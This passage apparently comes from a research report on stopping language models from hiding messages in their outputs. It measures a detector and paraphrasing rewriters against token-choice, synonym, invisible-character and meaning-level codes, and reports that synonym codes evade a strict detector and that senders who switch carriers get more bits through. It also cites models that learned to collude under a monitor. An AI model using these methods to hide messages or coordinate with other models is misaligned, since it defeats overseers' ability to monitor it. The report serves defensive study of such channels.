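The system's detector combines 17 measurements of a text into one score. Ten describe how probable the wording is according to two small models, five compare the two models' results, and two concern meaning, such as whether the answer addresses the prompt. If the score passes the threshold, Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models, rewrites the answer with instructions to keep the facts and change the wording. A separate scanner looks for invisible characters, and the system deletes any it finds, regardless of the detector's score.

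Dimgba and Williams tried a sensitive threshold, chosen for the best F1 score, and a strict one that aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. A message counts as broken if its intended reader can no longer recover all of it:

| Policy | Token-choice messages broken (of 104) | Synonym messages broken (of 104) | Invisible-character messages broken (of 104) | Clean answers altered (of 104) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
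| Rewrite everything | 104 | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| Rewrite above the sensitive threshold | 104 | 72 | 104 | 35 |
| Rewrite above the strict threshold | 51 | 1 | 104 | 1 |

The rewriter is the same in every row, so the detector accounts for the entire fall from 103 broken synonym messages to one. At the strict threshold, its alarms had a likelihood ratio of 1 for synonym messages, so they were no better at finding them than picking 1% of the answers at random.

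The detector's overall AUC of 0.904 obscures its low score for synonyms because it averages that score with 0.986 for token choice and the scanner's 1.000 for invisible characters.

### How much clean text each broken message costs

For rare messages, the number of clean answers that the operator alters for each message broken is about:

clean answers altered per message broken ≈ 1 / (base rate × likelihood ratio × share of flagged messages that the rewriter breaks)

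Rewriting everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it treats all text alike. If 1 in 100,000 answers carries a message in the given carrier, the rates from the table give:

| Policy | Synonyms | Token choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything | 101,000 | 100,000 |
| Rewrite above the sensitive threshold | 49,000 | 34,000 |
| Rewrite above the strict threshold | 100,000 | 2,000 |

For token choice, the strict threshold spares a great deal of clean text, though it misses half of the messages. For synonyms it saves nothing, and even the sensitive threshold only halves the number of clean answers altered per message. (The strict figures depend on a single flagged clean answer, so they are rough.)

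The token-choice figures are probably too favourable to the detector. Dimgba and Williams used a crude encoder, and one of its answers contained the words "pro Crastination" and "schedulING". A scheme like STEALTH, which leaves the word probabilities almost unchanged, would give the detector much less evidence, and its likelihood ratio could then fall close to 1 for token choice too.

### Senders who change carrier

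A sender can also exploit a detector that is weak on one carrier. In a four-round test on 48 of the answers, simulated senders could react to whether the previous message had arrived complete. The system rewrote only text flagged at a sensitive threshold. In the last round, senders who always repeated their first attempt got 10 bits through in total, those who could vary the code within one carrier got 12, and those who could switch between token choice and synonyms got 19. Every message that arrived complete used synonyms.

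This evidence is suggestive at best. The advantage of switching over repeating came from only six of the 48 answers, and no difference between the kinds of sender was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The senders also chose from a fixed list of codes, which had only one usable synonym code for 28 of the answers. A sender who could invent new codes might do better.

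Making the rewriter less predictable didn't help. When its output varied randomly, the senders who switched carriers got 20 bits through instead of 19. When the system rewrote everything in the main collection, synonym messages survived 10 of 312 rewrites with random variation and 1 of 104 when the rewriter always chose its most likely wording.

The study's other limits affect both policies. All the answers came from two models with about 7 billion parameters, responding to 20 prompts. A four-bit message also counts as broken when one bit is missing, so a "broken" message may still carry the other three. For token choice, though, the loss seems to have been nearly complete. The decoder returned 946 bits from the rewritten texts, and 469 were correct, about what guessing would produce.

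### What survives a rewrite

The case for rewriting as a defence goes back to Roger and Greenblatt's *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023). They built six schemes for hiding random messages in answers. They allowed themselves any programs and models, assuming that a language model acting alone would do no better. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the answers, most of which came from the stronger GPT-4. Rewriting almost always left less than 2 bits of the hidden message per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

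A sender limited to two bits per answer could still pass on a 128-bit encryption key in about 64 answers. One of the hardest schemes to remove hid the message in invented acronyms, which a rewriter can't easily tell from real ones.

The operator must trust the rewriter not to read the hidden message and carry it over, so Roger and Greenblatt used a weaker model than the one that wrote the text. But a weaker model may not understand the text well enough to change it safely. For example, the order of two function calls might encode one bit of the message, and only someone who knows the code well can tell whether swapping them would break the program. A weak model may also be unable to replace an unusual example with an equally good one. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising the writing model for choices like these, for instance using a large prime number that doesn't come from a standard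 cryptographic library.

Later work has been less encouraging. Mathew and colleagues trained models to collude under a monitor, and Dimgba and Williams report that the models learned codes that sometimes survived paraphrasing. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that rewriting weakened a hidden channel that frontier agents had already established. But agents that worked with a rewriter from the start still developed a hidden channel, and some rewrites changed facts.

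Codes carried by a text's meaning are the hardest to remove by rewriting. The two that Anwar and colleagues planted in loan summaries survived paraphrasing, and a rewriter more faithful to the meaning would preserve them too.

A code may still be usable after paraphrasing seems to have removed it. After aggressive paraphrasing, a decoder that relied on the words "employment" and "job" predicted only 38% of the loan decisions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. A result this far below chance suggests that the paraphraser often swapped one word for the other. If so, a receiver who knew about the rewriting could reverse the code and be right about 62% of the time.

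Anwar and colleagues also tried a different kind of rewriter on the model that tracked coin flips in four code words. They trained a small model to paraphrase its reasoning, rewarding the paraphraser for reducing the steganographic gap and penalizing it for changing the model's answer. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the text more useful to a model that didn't know the code. This would suit an operator who wants to read the hidden reasoning while preserving its effect on the model's answer. It wouldn't stop a leak, because the information would still reach the receiver.

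### The price of rewriting everything

Rewriting can add little to the computing cost. At OpenAI's prices in October 2023, having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's answers added about 5% to the bill, according to Roger and Greenblatt. The delay was more serious. GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4, so rewriting made each answer take about 50% longer. An agent that waits for a rewrite at every step of a long task is delayed each time. These prices and speeds are out of date, and Dimgba and Williams didn't measure either for their own system.

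Damage to the text is harder to estimate. Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-4 compare both the original and the rewritten answers with a reference answer. Quality barely fell on maths problems, but it fell by 8% on a varied set of instructions. They expected larger drops on poetry and other tasks where the exact wording matters.

In the loan summaries, the aggressive paraphraser changed "$11,457" to "more than $11,000", "12 years" to "a decade and a half" and "full-time" to "permanent". Its vague wording also hid high expenses, so a model that judged the paraphrased summaries became more accurate on loans it should accept (from 71% to 74%) and less accurate on those it should refuse. The mild paraphraser damaged about 3% of summaries, compared with 16% for the aggressive one, but fully removed only one of the six codes.

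Average quality scores can hide this kind of damage. In the four-round test by Dimgba and Williams, clean answers had an average similarity to their originals of 0.987, where 1 means identical. But 32 of the 48 were unchanged, and the 16 rewritten ones averaged 0.960. The same model rewrote the answers and measured their similarity, and no person checked the results. In one published example, the original answer advises graduate students to plan their time, and the rewrite adds that studying can feel overwhelming and that they should take breaks. This addition is harmless in study advice, but one of the same size could cause harm in a prescription or a contract.

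Some text has to stay exactly as it is. Rewording a quotation makes it inaccurate, changing a serial number makes it wrong, and renaming a function can break every program that calls it. The operator can exempt code and quotations from rewriting, but a sender will then prefer to hide messages there.

Rewriting every answer is worthwhile only if it costs less per answer than the expected loss it prevents. In the earlier example, one answer in a million carried a message and each message did $10,000 of harm, so the expected loss was one cent per answer. Even if rewriting were free and broke every message, a rewriter that damages 3% of answers would be worthwhile only if the average damaged answer cost less than about 33 cents. At 16%, the limit is about 6 cents. If one answer in 1,000 carried a message, the limits would be about $330 and $60. Rewriting everything is therefore hard to justify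 for ordinary customers, but may be reasonable for a source the operator has good reason to distrust.

### Policies in between

Simple rules can remove some carriers from all text with almost no computation. In StegoGuard-LM, deleting invisible characters broke every message hidden in them, without a language model rewriting the text. But the rule was too broad for general use because it deleted every character that Unicode classes as a format control, including those that Persian spelling and many emoji need.

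Formatting can be handled the same way. A short program that gave every heading the same capitalization and every list the same marker would completely remove the codes in heading capitals and list styles, which the aggressive paraphraser only weakened. This program would need exceptions too, because a numbered list may give steps in order and indentation has meaning in some programming languages.

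For messages hidden in the wording itself, the operator can rewrite all the text from a risky source and leave the rest alone. In the earlier example with 10 million transcripts a day, 100,000 came from fine-tuned models of unknown origin, and these contained five of the day's ten hidden messages. If the messages were in synonyms and the rewriter broke 99% of them, rewriting that 1% of the traffic would stop about five messages a day. Running the strict detector on all the traffic and rewriting only what it flagged would also alter about 1% of the traffic, but would stop one such message every ten days. As with lower thresholds for risky traffic, the advantage disappears if senders switch to other sources.

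Under either policy, the operator should run the screen before the rewriter and keep the original text. A rewritten answer reflects the rewriter's word probabilities, so it can't be used to test how the first model chose its words. Measuring the steganographic gap also requires the original, which has to be shown to two models. The operator must store the originals where the suspected receivers can't read them, or an agent with access to the logs could collect its messages there. If privacy rules or storage costs make it impossible to keep everything, the operator can keep the flagged originals and a random sample of the others, which may contain messages the detector missed.
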